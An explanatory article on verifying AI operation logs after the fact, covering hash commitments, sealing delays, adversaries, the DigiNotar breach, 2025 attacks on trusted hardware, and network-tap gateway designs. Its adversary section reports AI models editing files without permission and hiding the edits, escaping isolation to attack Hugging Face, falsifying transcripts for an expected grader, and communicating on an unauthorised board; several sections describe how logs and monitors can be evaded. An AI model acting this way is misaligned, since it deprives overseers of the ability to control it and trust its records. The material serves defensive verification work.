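# Checking AI Operation Logs After the Fact: Tamper Resistance and Acceptable Delay

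## What an AI operation log is and how it is checked after the fact

An AI operation log records the requests an AI system received, the answers it gave, the actions it took in other software, or the computations that ran on its chips. The operator runs the system and must account for it, and the verifier checks that account. Papers often call the operator the "prover", a term from computer security. In a check after the fact, the operator secures its records as the system runs, so that it cannot later change them undetected. The verifier examines some of these records days, months or even years later, rather than watching the system at work.

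Such logs matter in two settings. Within an organisation, or between firms that do business with each other, they help people reconstruct what an AI agent did and who authorised it. Under a law or an agreement between states, they would let a regulator or a foreign government confirm that large data centres ran only permitted work. In that second setting, the operator may be a company or a state, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party. Many organisations already log their agents, though mostly in forms they can edit. The data-centre schemes exist mainly as designs.

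### What goes into a record

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database, a command line or an e-mail account. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, take the case of a coding agent that deletes a company's live database. Investigators then need to know which command ran, which safety rule the software applied beforehand and whether a person approved. The proposed log therefore holds eight fields for every action:

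- the action that the model proposed
- the verdict of any automatic policy check
- the human approval, with the approver's identity and the question put to that person
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the documents and tool outputs that the agent had drawn on
- the versions of the code in use
- where one agent works for another, who delegated the task and with what authority

The proposed action and the executed command have separate fields because they can differ. The design leaves out the model's written reasoning, which varies between providers, raises privacy concerns and may fall under contractual bans on logging. An investigator can follow what the agent did but learns less about why it did it.

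*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar list and warns that the links between a result and its origins take the most resources to record and search. It also reports that a cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. People can also tamper with logs, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) includes the alteration or deletion of logs after an incident among the dangers its design addresses.

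In a data centre, the unit of record may instead be an inference request (a prompt to a trained model) with its answer, a step in training a model, or a block of network traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) deals with work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. Under its scheme, the operator declares its models' weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine a model's behaviour), the training data and code, and the prompts and outputs from use. The operator also provides supporting information, such as intermediate results and figures on how heavily the hardware was used.

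### Hashes and commitments

Much of this is secret, so the verifier takes a hash of it rather than a copy. A hash is a short, fixed-length value calculated from the data. Under NIST's definition, it must be infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen hash, or to find two different inputs with the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input into 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

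A hash can serve as a commitment, a value that fixes data without revealing it and lets anyone check the data later. Suppose an agent deletes a database at 14:02 and its record contains the entry "human approval: none". At 14:03 the company sends an auditor the hash of that record. A month later a manager changes the entry to "human approval: yes". The auditor asks for the record, hashes it, gets a different value and knows that somebody has altered the record.

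A cryptographic commitment should be both binding and hiding. It is binding if the party that made it cannot find a different message that also fits, and hiding if the other party cannot work out the message from it. A plain hash is binding but often not hiding. According to lecture slides from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, a hash of the message alone hides the message only if the message is unpredictable. If the record can only contain "yes" or "none", and the auditor can guess the rest, the auditor can hash both versions and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to hash the message together with a long, secret random number, which the company discloses only when it opens the record.

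*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) considers a chatbot that sends its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the system hashes each token's packet separately and the packet contains nothing else unpredictable, the verifier can read the whole answer using a table of only about 200,000 hashes, one per token in the model's vocabulary. Longer passages are harder to recover. A specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second can compute about 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month, enough to try every sequence of up to 3.9 tokens if each token has 200,000 possibilities. Real text is more predictable, and with 1,000 plausible candidates for each token, the limit rises to about 7 tokens. The paper therefore suggests putting at least ten tokens in each packet or computing a single hash over many packets.

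A commitment makes a log tamper-evident, meaning that others can detect a change, but the operator can still edit its own files. A tamper-resistant log is hard to change in the first place, for instance because it sits on storage that accepts each entry only once. Sealing a record means computing a commitment to it and giving that commitment to someone the operator does not control. The handover is essential because an operator with the only copy of the hash could replace it along with the record. In practice, designers link the hashes of many records into chains and trees, so one short value covers them all.

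### One request, from capture to response

In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a customer's inference request reaches the data centre encrypted, and a gateway decrypts it. A monitoring device on the network line captures the request on its way to the chips and the answer on its way out. The device hashes this traffic in groups of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre. The operator receives a copy of that signal, so it can confirm that no secrets leave with the hashes. The record is sealed once the verifier holds the hash.

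The operator stores the question, the answer and an index of which hash covers which text. It must keep all three for the retention period, the time the rules require it to keep the original data behind a commitment. The verifier later selects a hash to check. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two questions produced answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The selected hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator looks this up in the index and sends both questions, with the covered parts of the answers, to a secured cluster.

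In the next step, re-execution, the cluster runs the same model on the same questions, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the result equals the sealed value, the verifier has good reason to believe that the original chips did the work the operator described. The same model can give slightly different results when the hardware, the software or the grouping of requests changes, so the operator also has to log those details to make an exact match possible. A separate test then checks whether the work was allowed. If something is wrong, the verifier may ask for clarification, investigate, demand a pause or impose a penalty.

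*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four moments in such a process, with three intervals between them. The moments are the act, the commitment, the check and the enforcement.

| Interval | Runs from | Runs to | What can happen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing interval | the operation | the sealing of its record | someone changes the record and leaves no trace |
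| Verification delay | the sealing | the check | a violation goes on unseen |
| Response time | the finding | an action that stops or offsets the violation | a known violation goes on |

The delay before a record is sealed determines how long someone has to falsify it, while the delays before checking and acting determine how long an operator can benefit from a violation. Suppose a system seals records every minute, checks them after 30 days and acts ten days after a finding. Anyone who wants to falsify a record has one minute to do it, but an operator that runs a forbidden workload can benefit from it for about forty days. Sealing every second would not shorten the forty days, and checking after a week would not make old records harder to forge.

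Bindschaedler and colleagues describe how an intruder who takes over the computer running an agent could tamper with its log. Any change to entries the recorder has already sealed will show, but the intruder can still rewrite entries made since the last sealing. More frequent sealing leaves fewer entries exposed but does not eliminate the risk. Entries the computer writes after the takeover may also be false when they are first recorded.

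The other two intervals determine how much risk accumulates, and how much is tolerable depends on how fast the harm becomes permanent. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator with 200,000 chips could hide about 40 megabits a second in the wording of its models' answers, even with re-execution in place. At that rate, a stolen or forbidden one-terabyte model could be smuggled out in under three days. A monthly check might produce strong evidence of the theft, but it would come after the response window, the period in which a response can still prevent the lasting gain or the harm.

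### Why the checks come late

That danger is a reason to check records immediately, but confidentiality is one obstacle. The records contain what AI companies guard most closely, including model weights, algorithms and customers' conversations. Harack and colleagues would open them only in a facility that releases nothing except the result, with hardware that both sides have inspected and possibly on neutral territory. This process is poorly suited to cases where a customer is waiting for an answer. The verifier generally wants short delays, while the operator may prefer long ones because holding the data back eases its fears about security. But quick rounds of checking can also make an agreement more stable, which both sides may value.

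Re-execution also takes a lot of compute. A cluster of 100,000 chips might generate 200 million tokens per second, and repeating all of it would take another cluster of roughly the same size. A verifier that can wait needs far less hardware, because it can re-run a sample on a smaller cluster at its own pace. The size of the sealed unit also affects how much compute is needed. If one hash covered a month of traffic, checking it would mean recomputing the whole month.

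A third reason is that the check can improve after the evidence is captured. Software that screens records for forbidden uses will miss some tricks, but if the operator has to keep the original records, the verifier can check them again with better software. A violator would then have to fool tools that do not exist yet. This helps expose past violations and may deter future ones, but it does not undo harm that has already been done.

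Even when a check happens late, the operator can be kept from using the result until it is finished. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which the hardware encrypts a newly trained model with keys from both the operator and the verifier. The operator cannot use the model until the verifier has finished its tests and released its key. The delay then costs the operator money instead of exposing everyone else to risk, which gives the operator a reason to cooperate quickly. The scheme works much better for finished models than for chatbot answers.

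### Changed, untrue or missing

A check can separately test whether anyone changed a log, whether the log is true, and whether anything is missing from it. Hashes show whether the log was changed. In tests on simulated agent workloads, the complete system of Bindschaedler and colleagues detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every attempt to present two versions of the history, without false alarms.

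Sealing a log entry preserves it even if it is false. For inference and training, re-execution is a strong test of whether an entry is true. Most agent actions, such as deleting a database, can't usefully be repeated, so the verifier has to look for other evidence, such as a signature that only the human approver could have made. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend such a signature for the approval field, in place of a line of text that any software could have written.

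Omissions are the hardest to find. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly does not aim for completeness: if an agent acts through a channel that bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for the action and no visible gap. Harack and colleagues note that institutions can similarly show a verifier one information system and keep another secret. Omissions are somewhat easier to detect in data centres, where the verifier can insist on capturing all traffic on every line in and out, and can compare the work it has confirmed with the capacity of the chips. If the confirmed work fills that capacity, little room remains for other work.

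A record can also be unaltered, true and complete but still describe a violation. For example, an operator might honestly declare training data that includes prohibited biological sequences. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four subgoals, and subgoal 1B covers this case. Subgoal 1A is to confirm that the declared work took place as described, and 1B is to confirm that this work complies with the rules. Subgoal 2A is to establish that known data centres did no large-scale undeclared work, and 2B is to establish that no undeclared data centres or large scattered collections of chips exist.

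A violator will choose whichever of the four offers the best chance of escape, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part. Sealed records can support the first three subgoals but contribute almost nothing to 2B, because a secret data centre produces no records to seal. Finding such a centre depends on other methods, such as tracking chips, examining electricity use and gathering intelligence.

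## Who might falsify the record, and at which point

Five parties may want to tamper with an AI operation log or take advantage of it: the operator, an insider, an outside intruder, the AI system itself and the verifier. Each can reach different parts of the system, so a safeguard against one may not work against another. Write-once storage, for example, stops an administrator from editing last month's entries, but an operator that owns the storage can replace the whole device.

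### The five adversaries

The operator can falsify the record at more points than anyone else, because it owns the machines, chooses the recording software, keeps the original records and usually holds the keys that sign them. It may want to hide forbidden work or avoid liability after an accident. It cannot easily alter what others hold, such as sealed values it has already sent to the verifier. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* notes that if the operator runs an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to existing ones, readers still have to trust the operator.

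An insider is an employee or contractor with part of the operator's access, such as a database administrator or a manager who wants an approval to appear in the file. Insiders usually act without the operator's knowledge, so the operator can help stop them, for instance by making sure the people who run the agents cannot also administer the logs. This separation of duties fails if the insider is following the operator's orders.

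An outside intruder starts with no access and gains it step by step. Entries written after a takeover may be false from the start, so investigators need to know when the takeover happened, which may be weeks before anyone noticed it.

The AI system can alter its own log if it has or can gain access to the files. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the model edited files it had no permission to change and then kept those edits out of the change history. In another incident in 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got around their isolation controls and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with the evaluation group METR, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents wrongly believed that a scoring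 program would check how they had completed their task. An agent may therefore prepare for a check even if nobody has told it to expect one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* concludes that evidence about agents should not depend entirely on editable records in an environment the agents can influence.

The verifier has less to gain from a false log, but it may use its access to steal secrets. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes that the verifier wants the operator's model weights, code and training data. Such a verifier could hide a transmitter in its monitoring equipment or try to guess confidential text from the hashes. In the agent log of Bindschaedler and colleagues, the operator encrypts each entry with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. However, all the keys for a batch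 of entries derive from a single batch key, and an auditor who obtains that key, for instance through a subpoena, can read the entire batch.

Fear of the verifier also affects how well the log resists falsification, because it is a major reason for leaving the original data with the operator, who could then destroy them.

### Before the record is sealed

The simplest way to falsify a log is to leave the operation out of it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* reports that in the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. A recorder attached only to approved channels would miss such traffic.

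The main safeguard is to capture records at a point that all traffic must pass. In a data centre, the verifier can install its own devices on the network lines. Switching them off would not help the operator much, because the verifier would notice that their hashes had stopped arriving. To go unnoticed, as Cankaya points out, the operator would also have to make the devices produce plausible false hashes. For agents, a monitoring program can look for missing entries, but only if an independent source shows which entries to expect. For example, an auditor can compare the agent's log with a payment system's own list of payments.

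An adversary who cannot keep an event from being recorded may be able to change the entry before it is sealed. Faster sealing leaves less time to do this. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* suggests that high-impact events, such as human approvals and changes to an agent's privileges, may need immediate or individual sealing, while routine messages can wait for a periodic batch. Batching reduces overhead, but it gives anyone who can get an event classed as routine more time to alter its entry.

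Hashing entries quickly is also of limited use if the hashing software runs on the same computer as the agent, because an intruder who controls that computer can change an entry before the software hashes it. A separate capture device makes this harder, provided that the intruder cannot also tamper with the device.

### Rewriting the log: the DigiNotar breach

After sealing, a changed entry no longer matches its hash. Deleting entries from the end of the log can be harder to notice. If an intruder deletes the last 100 of 1,000 linked entries, the remaining 900 still link correctly. Only someone who holds one of the deleted entries, or a sealed value that covers one, can tell that the log was once longer. The sealed value can't restore the deleted entries, so recovering them requires a copy on another machine.

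The 2011 breach of DigiNotar shows what can happen when an operator neither seals its logs nor stores them separately. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, which browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. The security company Fox-IT investigated the breach and reported its findings in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012).

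The intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network of the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT found that the intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers. DigiNotar generally kept the logs on those servers, where the intruder had full administrative rights, and it had no secure central network logging. Prins reported that somebody had deleted parts of the logs that would have revealed more about how the false certificates were made. The intruder had also deleted or altered database records.

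As a result, Hoogstraaten and colleagues could use suspicious log entries as inconclusive clues, but could not treat their absence as evidence that nothing had happened. One server, which issued government certificates and legally binding electronic signatures, had logs that appeared intact in September 2011. Yet Fox-IT had found traces of the intruder there, along with two serial numbers that matched no trusted certificate. In the final report, almost a year later, the investigators still could not rule out that the intruder had used this server to issue certificates that nobody had found.

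DigiNotar discovered the fraud through a different set of records. On 19 July, it restored an automatic test that had stopped working, and the test showed that some certificates did not match the back-office administrative records. The company revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the breach. But it had missed a certificate for Google's websites, and that certificate's serial number did not appear in the certificate system. Attackers used the certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. On 28 August, a Gmail user reported a browser warning on a public forum, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 50 days after the intruder had created it.

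After the intrusion, nobody could reliably identify DigiNotar's genuine certificates, because the intruder could have made forgeries with the same serial numbers and dates. Browser makers and the Dutch government stopped trusting the company, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September. An AI operator with compromised logs could similarly be unable to prove that its permitted operations had been permitted.

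The breach is strong evidence against keeping the only log on the machine it describes. It is weaker evidence for cryptographic sealing, because the intruder controlled the servers while they were issuing the false certificates. Sealing could have preserved the entries made before the takeover and exposed later deletions, but the intruder could still have stopped the software from recording a new certificate. The comparison with the back office would still have been necessary.

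### False dates and split views

Backdating means giving a record a date before it was created. In the earlier example of an agent that deleted a database at 14:02, a manager could write an approval that evening and date it 14:01. If the company has to send every record's hash to an outside timestamping service within a minute, the approval will stand out because its hash arrived hours late.

A timestamp applied when a record is sealed proves only that the record existed by then. The event may have happened earlier, and an operator can prepare an approval in advance and seal it when it becomes useful. The operator can also misstate times by less than the sealing interval with little risk of discovery.

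The order of events can be uncertain even if nobody is cheating. When many agents submit records at once, delays and batching may cause an outside service to register them in the wrong order. This matters in a dispute over whether an approval came before an action. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends a central controller that numbers the events and links each one to its predecessor. But if the operator runs that controller, the verifier has to trust its numbering.

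An operator that cannot alter a log may instead keep two versions of it and show one to a regulator and the other to a customer. Each version can be complete and internally consistent, so the readers will discover this split view only if they compare sealed values or all look up those values in the same public place. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that if a recorder publishes two values for the same batch, the earlier one should count as authentic and the later one as evidence of misconduct.

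### Stolen keys and the 2025 attacks on trusted hardware

A recorder usually signs its entries with a secret key so others can tell which device produced them. Anyone who copies the key can sign false entries that appear to come from the recorder. Later entries are the main concern, since outsiders may already hold sealed values for earlier ones. Some logging schemes replace the key regularly to limit the damage.

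Operators can store a key in hardware that never releases it, but an intruder may still be able to use the key without copying it. DigiNotar kept its certificate keys in a separate security module, which staff activated with smartcards. An intruder on the certificate servers could use any key that was active. DigiNotar had almost no records of when staff had used the cards, so Fox-IT looked for indirect evidence, such as automatically signed files that the servers could have produced only with an active key.

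Another approach is to run the recorder and keep its key in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, which is a protected part of an ordinary processor. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE can prevent a cloud provider from seeing what its own machines compute. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it ran the code the customer wanted. A verifier could use attestations to confirm that an operator's machine was running the agreed recording software. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page says the technology is meant to protect data even from attackers who fully control the machine.

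In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University defeated this protection on current server hardware. They placed a device on the connection between the processor and its memory, observed the encrypted data passing through and recovered the keys that sign attestations. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the work covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 series. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had targeted third-generation processors with an older type of memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also acknowledges that the researchers compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data.

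According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers used the keys to forge an Intel attestation with nonsensical contents that still passed at the highest level of trust. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running work on graphics processors outside the protected environment. An operator could use the same approach to do undeclared work on its chips while presenting a valid signature for something else.

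Intel and AMD both classify physical attacks of this kind as out of scope for their products, and AMD plans no mitigation. That may be acceptable to a cloud customer mainly worried about network intruders, but it is a serious limitation when the operator is the suspect, because the operator has the machines in its own building and plenty of time to attach a device. The verifier then has to rely on guards, cameras or regular inspections as well as on the chip's attestation.

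### Destroyed originals and false accounts

An operator can leave the hashes untouched and destroy the data behind them. The verifier can then prove that a record existed but cannot find out what was in it. Public sealing does not prevent this. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it guarantees only that a commitment exists, and that the parties need a separate arrangement to keep the records, proofs and decryption keys available. Losing the key to an encrypted record has the same effect as deleting the record.

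The most direct safeguard is a second copy held by an independent custodian, though secrets can also leak from that copy. If the operator insists on keeping the only copy, the rules can treat a missing record as a failed check. This removes much of the incentive to destroy evidence, but the verifier may still be unable to tell a deliberate deletion from a broken disk.

The last method is to commit to a false account from the start. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* describes a compromised logging system that suppresses the real message between two agents and seals a harmless substitute. The substitute will pass later hash checks, so the verifier needs evidence from outside the logging system. If the verifier can't re-run the operation, it can compare the entry with the records of the affected database or e-mail service, or require each participant to sign its own messages. If the logging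 system holds the only record of an event, a false entry may be impossible to expose.

The table summarises these attacks and includes the verifier's attempt to steal secrets.

| Attack | Who is well placed to carry it out | Main safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never recording an operation | operator, intruder, AI system | capture on every known channel; comparison with independent records | unknown channels and secret sites |
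| Changing a record before sealing | operator, insider, intruder, AI system | rapid sealing on a separate device | changes within the sealing interval; tampering with the device |
| Rewriting or cutting off the log | insider, intruder, AI system, operator | linked hashes, with recent values held outside | the verifier can detect the loss but needs a copy to reverse it |
| Backdating | operator, insider | outside timestamps and a deadline for sealing | small errors in time; records prepared in advance |
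| Showing split views | operator, intruder | comparison of sealed values among readers | readers who never compare |
| Stealing or misusing the signing key | operator, intruder, insider | protected hardware, regular key changes and physical security | false entries until someone notices; physical attacks on the chip |
| Destroying the original data | operator, insider, intruder | independent copies; penalties for missing records | doubt about whether the loss was an accident |
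| Committing to a false account | operator, intruder, AI system | re-execution, outside records and separate signatures | events with no independent witness |
| Using the check to steal secrets | verifier | release of hashes and results only; operator's inspection of outgoing signals | hidden transmitters and corrupt inspectors |

### Company audits and agreements between rival states

For an internal audit, a company can usually assume that its leadership wants an accurate log. The likely adversaries are an employee, an intruder or an agent. The company can use its authority to guard against all of them by assigning the logs to a separate team, buying hardware from a supplier it trusts and letting the auditors read the original records. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider linked hashes and write-once storage sufficient in this case. Disputes between companies require more, because each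 side may suspect the other of rewriting its log. An outside service can hold the sealed values if the companies have agreed on one beforehand.

An internal audit also often starts with a known incident, such as a deleted database, and looks for the cause. A state checking a rival may have no incident to investigate and has to find out whether a violation happened at all, so missing records matter much more. Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. The model, chips and data centre would all be legitimate, and only the content of the requests would reveal the problem.

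For verification between rival states, Cankaya assumes the operator is a government working with all its domestic companies. The separation of duties that protects a company's log then helps little, because the administrator, the cloud provider and the local auditor may all answer to the same government. The verifier is an equally powerful alliance on the other side, and both sides have some of the world's most advanced hacking capabilities.

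Cankaya's design treats any digital chip as untrustworthy unless the party relying on it made and assembled it at home, and applies a similar rule to software that nobody can formally verify. This leaves very little equipment that both sides can trust. Attestations from commercial processors would therefore be a poor basis for an agreement even without the physical attacks of 2025, because a government might pressure the manufacturer. The design instead uses several simple monitoring devices from different supply chains and compares their results. People or sensors guard the equipment continuously, and inspectors take random samples of the parts that both sides can examine.

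A state could also build a replica of the monitoring system, test attacks on it in secret and use only those that work reliably. Cankaya argues that this is still difficult, because an attack has to get through every layer at once, every time, and a state that wants to remain in the agreement cannot risk being caught. The state may find it easier to interfere with the equipment during manufacture or construction, before monitoring begins.

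The operator needs protection from the verifier too. A malicious monitoring device could leak secrets through its normal fibre connection, a hidden channel such as radio signals, or a bribed inspector. Cankaya proposes copying the fibre signal to the operator, monitoring the site for unusual emissions, and letting the operator insist on inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another. A company's internal auditors rarely need such precautions.

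These measures also have to be affordable. Cankaya expects that political and commercial acceptance will require a system that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The proposal is a working draft that describes its threat model as under-developed. In particular, it leaves open how much hidden computing would defeat an agreement, which affects how many of these attacks a verifier has to prevent.

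## Capturing the records and storing them until they are checked

An operator can record what an AI system does in the application that runs it, in the operating system underneath, on the chip or on the network links. An application can record what an event means, for instance that a manager approved a deletion, but people and agents can often bypass it. A device on a network cable is much harder to avoid, but it captures only the data that passes through. A company investigating its own agents will usually want the application's record, while a state checking a rival's data centre will have more use for the network record, because omissions matter most there.

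### Recorders in the application and the operating system

Most agent logs come from the application. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the recorder is part of the software that passes an agent's requests to its tools. It therefore receives the proposed action, the policy check, the approval and the result together, which no recorder at a lower layer of the system can do.

A recorder of this kind cannot show that every event reached it. It numbers and links entries as they arrive, so an event that never arrives leaves no gap in the numbers and no broken link. Suppose an agent has permission to run scripts and writes one that connects directly to a database and deletes 400 customer accounts. The recorder makes one entry for running the script and none for the deletions, yet the log's numbers have no gaps and all its hashes match.

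Bindschaedler and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of auditing by software. As future work, they suggest running the software that handles tool requests in a trusted execution environment, where an attestation can show that nobody has modified it. The verifier would then no longer have to trust the operator's claim that the recorder was switched on. But it would still have to trust the attestation key, which is difficult after the 2025 hardware attacks if the operator is the suspect. The tools would also have to reject requests that don't come through this software, because otherwise the agent could bypass the recorder.

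The operating system handles every file, program and network connection on a machine, so a recorder at that level would capture the script's connection to the database. Some existing recorders of this kind are tamper-evident and use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs in the core of the system. Their records show that a program sent data to a database, but not why or with whose approval. Anyone with full administrative rights can switch the recorder off or replace the operating system.

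Baker and colleagues outline a way to prevent this in AI data centres. It relies on secure boot, a hardware feature that lets a machine start only if its system software carries an approved signature. Before each job, the operator declares whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the model and data will be stored. The system software checks the declaration, or logs the data needed for a later check, and issues a signed certificate for the job.

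The operator might still withhold a certificate, so the chip also keeps a count of the certificates it has issued. If the count is 1,000 and the operator hands over 998, the verifier knows two are missing. Each time the verifier asks for the count, it sends a new random number that the signed reply must contain, so the operator cannot reuse an old reply. The verifier can also add up the computing time on the certificates and compare it with the time the chips were running.

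With these additions, a software log can provide evidence that it is complete, but only if the machine's owner cannot defeat secure boot. An operator could also mix in chips that lack the agreed software, so each compliant chip would have to verify that every chip it exchanges data with is running that software. Recognising a model or dataset that the operator has disguised remains an unsolved problem.

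### Recorders on or beside the chip

A recorder built into an AI chip has the most direct access to the code and data the chip processes. With any method outside the chip, inspectors have to infer some of this from traffic, power use or people's statements. The drawback is that the same hardware does the work and records it. Chip makers want high performance and early release dates, which can conflict with security. Baker and colleagues report that researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024 alone. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

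A separate processor beside the chip could avoid part of this problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could also read part of the chip's internal state. The processor could then sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than a certain amount of computing", without revealing the exact amount. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and the parties could also choose to have it permanently disable the chip.

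The same processor could enforce rules, for example by refusing to run a training job above an agreed size. That would make it more powerful than a recorder, but possibly harder for an operator to accept. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules. An agreement that must cover chips already in use therefore needs something easier to add.

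### Recorders on the network

A network tap copies the traffic on a link, and engineers can attach one without changing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that traffic between individual chips runs at terabytes per second and traffic between servers at around 100 gigabytes per second. Even at the slower rate, a tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so taps inside the data centre would have to take random samples or process the data immediately.

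They would also miss anything the machines exchange below the level of the tap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, gives the example of Google's pods, groups of closely connected chips that can number more than 9,000. If the taps sit only between pods, an entire training run for a leading model could finish inside one pod without sending its traffic through any of them. Short links within a rack are often copper, which is harder to tap than optical fibre. A piece of glass can split the light in a fibre, whereas a tap on copper has to read the electrical signal and send it on. Tapping copper would probably require help from the chip or switch manufacturer and at least a year of preparation.

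Traffic between the data centre and the outside world is far smaller, because users mostly send and receive text. Cankaya calculates that a unit of 256 chips serving a chatbot sends out less than one gigabit per second, which a cheap network card could handle. 200,000 chips would send out about 600 gigabits per second. Even with a hundred times that traffic, the monitoring hardware would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01% of the $9.3 billion estimated for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Taps on the links to storage would cost an estimated 0.3–0.5% as much as the data centre, and taps on the optical links between chips would cost 0.2–1.5% as much.

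| Place of capture | What it records well | What it can miss | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | the meaning of an action, policy checks, approvals | actions that go around the recorder | the operator controls the software |
| Operating system | files, programs and connections on one machine | reasons and approvals | secure boot has to withstand the machine's owner |
| Chip or its enclosure | code, data and instructions where the work happens | work on chips without the recorder | hardware flaws; new chips or enclosures |
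| Links inside the data centre | data exchanged in training and large-scale inference | exchanges within a rack or pod | enormous volumes; copper links |
| Data-centre boundary | requests, instructions and results | secret work inside, and traffic by any other route | physical security of the whole site |

The data centre's boundary is the best place to start capturing records. It is cheap to monitor, and an operator normally has to get the results of secret work out to benefit from them. But a boundary tap does not detect the secret work itself, and some valuable results are very small. For example, an operator might train a model for months and need to send out only a short answer. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend combining their boundary device with other evidence of how the chips were used, such as records from taps inside the data centre.

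### The gateway at the data-centre boundary

Cankaya and colleagues designed their Secure Gateway Device for two parties that distrust each other. The device has to handle millions of packets per second with little delay. Once the operator's front-end server has decrypted a customer's request, the gateway takes three steps:

1. The gateway cleans the packet headers, which contain addresses and other technical information. Some header fields can hold almost any value, so a sender could use them for hidden messages. The gateway overwrites these fields and keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right connection.
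2. The gateway holds each packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the timing carries little hidden information.
3. A hash processor computes one hash for each group of packets and sends it to the verifier. It hashes only the contents, since the headers have changed and the operator would not normally keep them.

The model's answer goes through the same steps on its way out. Both parties receive each hash at almost the same time and can timestamp it themselves, which makes it hard to later dispute when the record was sealed.

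When the gateway cleans a header, it can set some fields to zero, but others must be unpredictable because an outside attacker who could guess them might take over a connection. Either the operator or the verifier could hide messages in these random values if it chose them alone, so the two parties generate them together using a coin-flip protocol. Each party's device picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it. Once both commitments have arrived, the devices reveal the numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to fix its number before seeing the other's. The devices prepare long lists of these values in advance and use them in order, so packets do not have to wait.

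Both parties still need to know that the equipment is following these rules, so the design uses optical splitters, passive pieces of glass that send part of the light in a fibre to a second receiver. The operator compares its copy of the hash processor's signal with hashes it computes from the original traffic. If the processor sent 32 bytes of a stolen model in place of a 32-byte hash, the operator would see a mismatch. Optical isolators prevent the operator from using its copy of the signal to interfere with the verifier's.

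The hash processor could also leak secrets through the timing of correct hashes. To prevent this, another device, controlled by the operator, releases the hashes at regular times. The operator might use that device to alter a hash, so the verifier watches its output through another splitter. Only one party therefore has to trust each processor, and the other can observe what it does.

This arrangement matters for rival states that have no chips they both trust. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues (2026), which concluded that no single technique can sufficiently assure a buyer that a highly capable adversary has not tampered with a chip's design or manufacture. With the splitters, the two sides need to agree only on simple optical parts. However, a splitter reveals a leak without blocking it. When the operator notices a wrong hash, it can disconnect the fibre and complain,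 but the verifier has already received any secret the hash contained.

If the data centre encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway hashes the encrypted version. The operator then has to store the encryption keys with the records and supply them for the check after the connections have ended. This is a problem if the keys exist only inside secure hardware that the operator cannot read. Cankaya expects such encryption to become more common and argues that verification schemes need to prepare for it.

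### Leakage, physical security and testing

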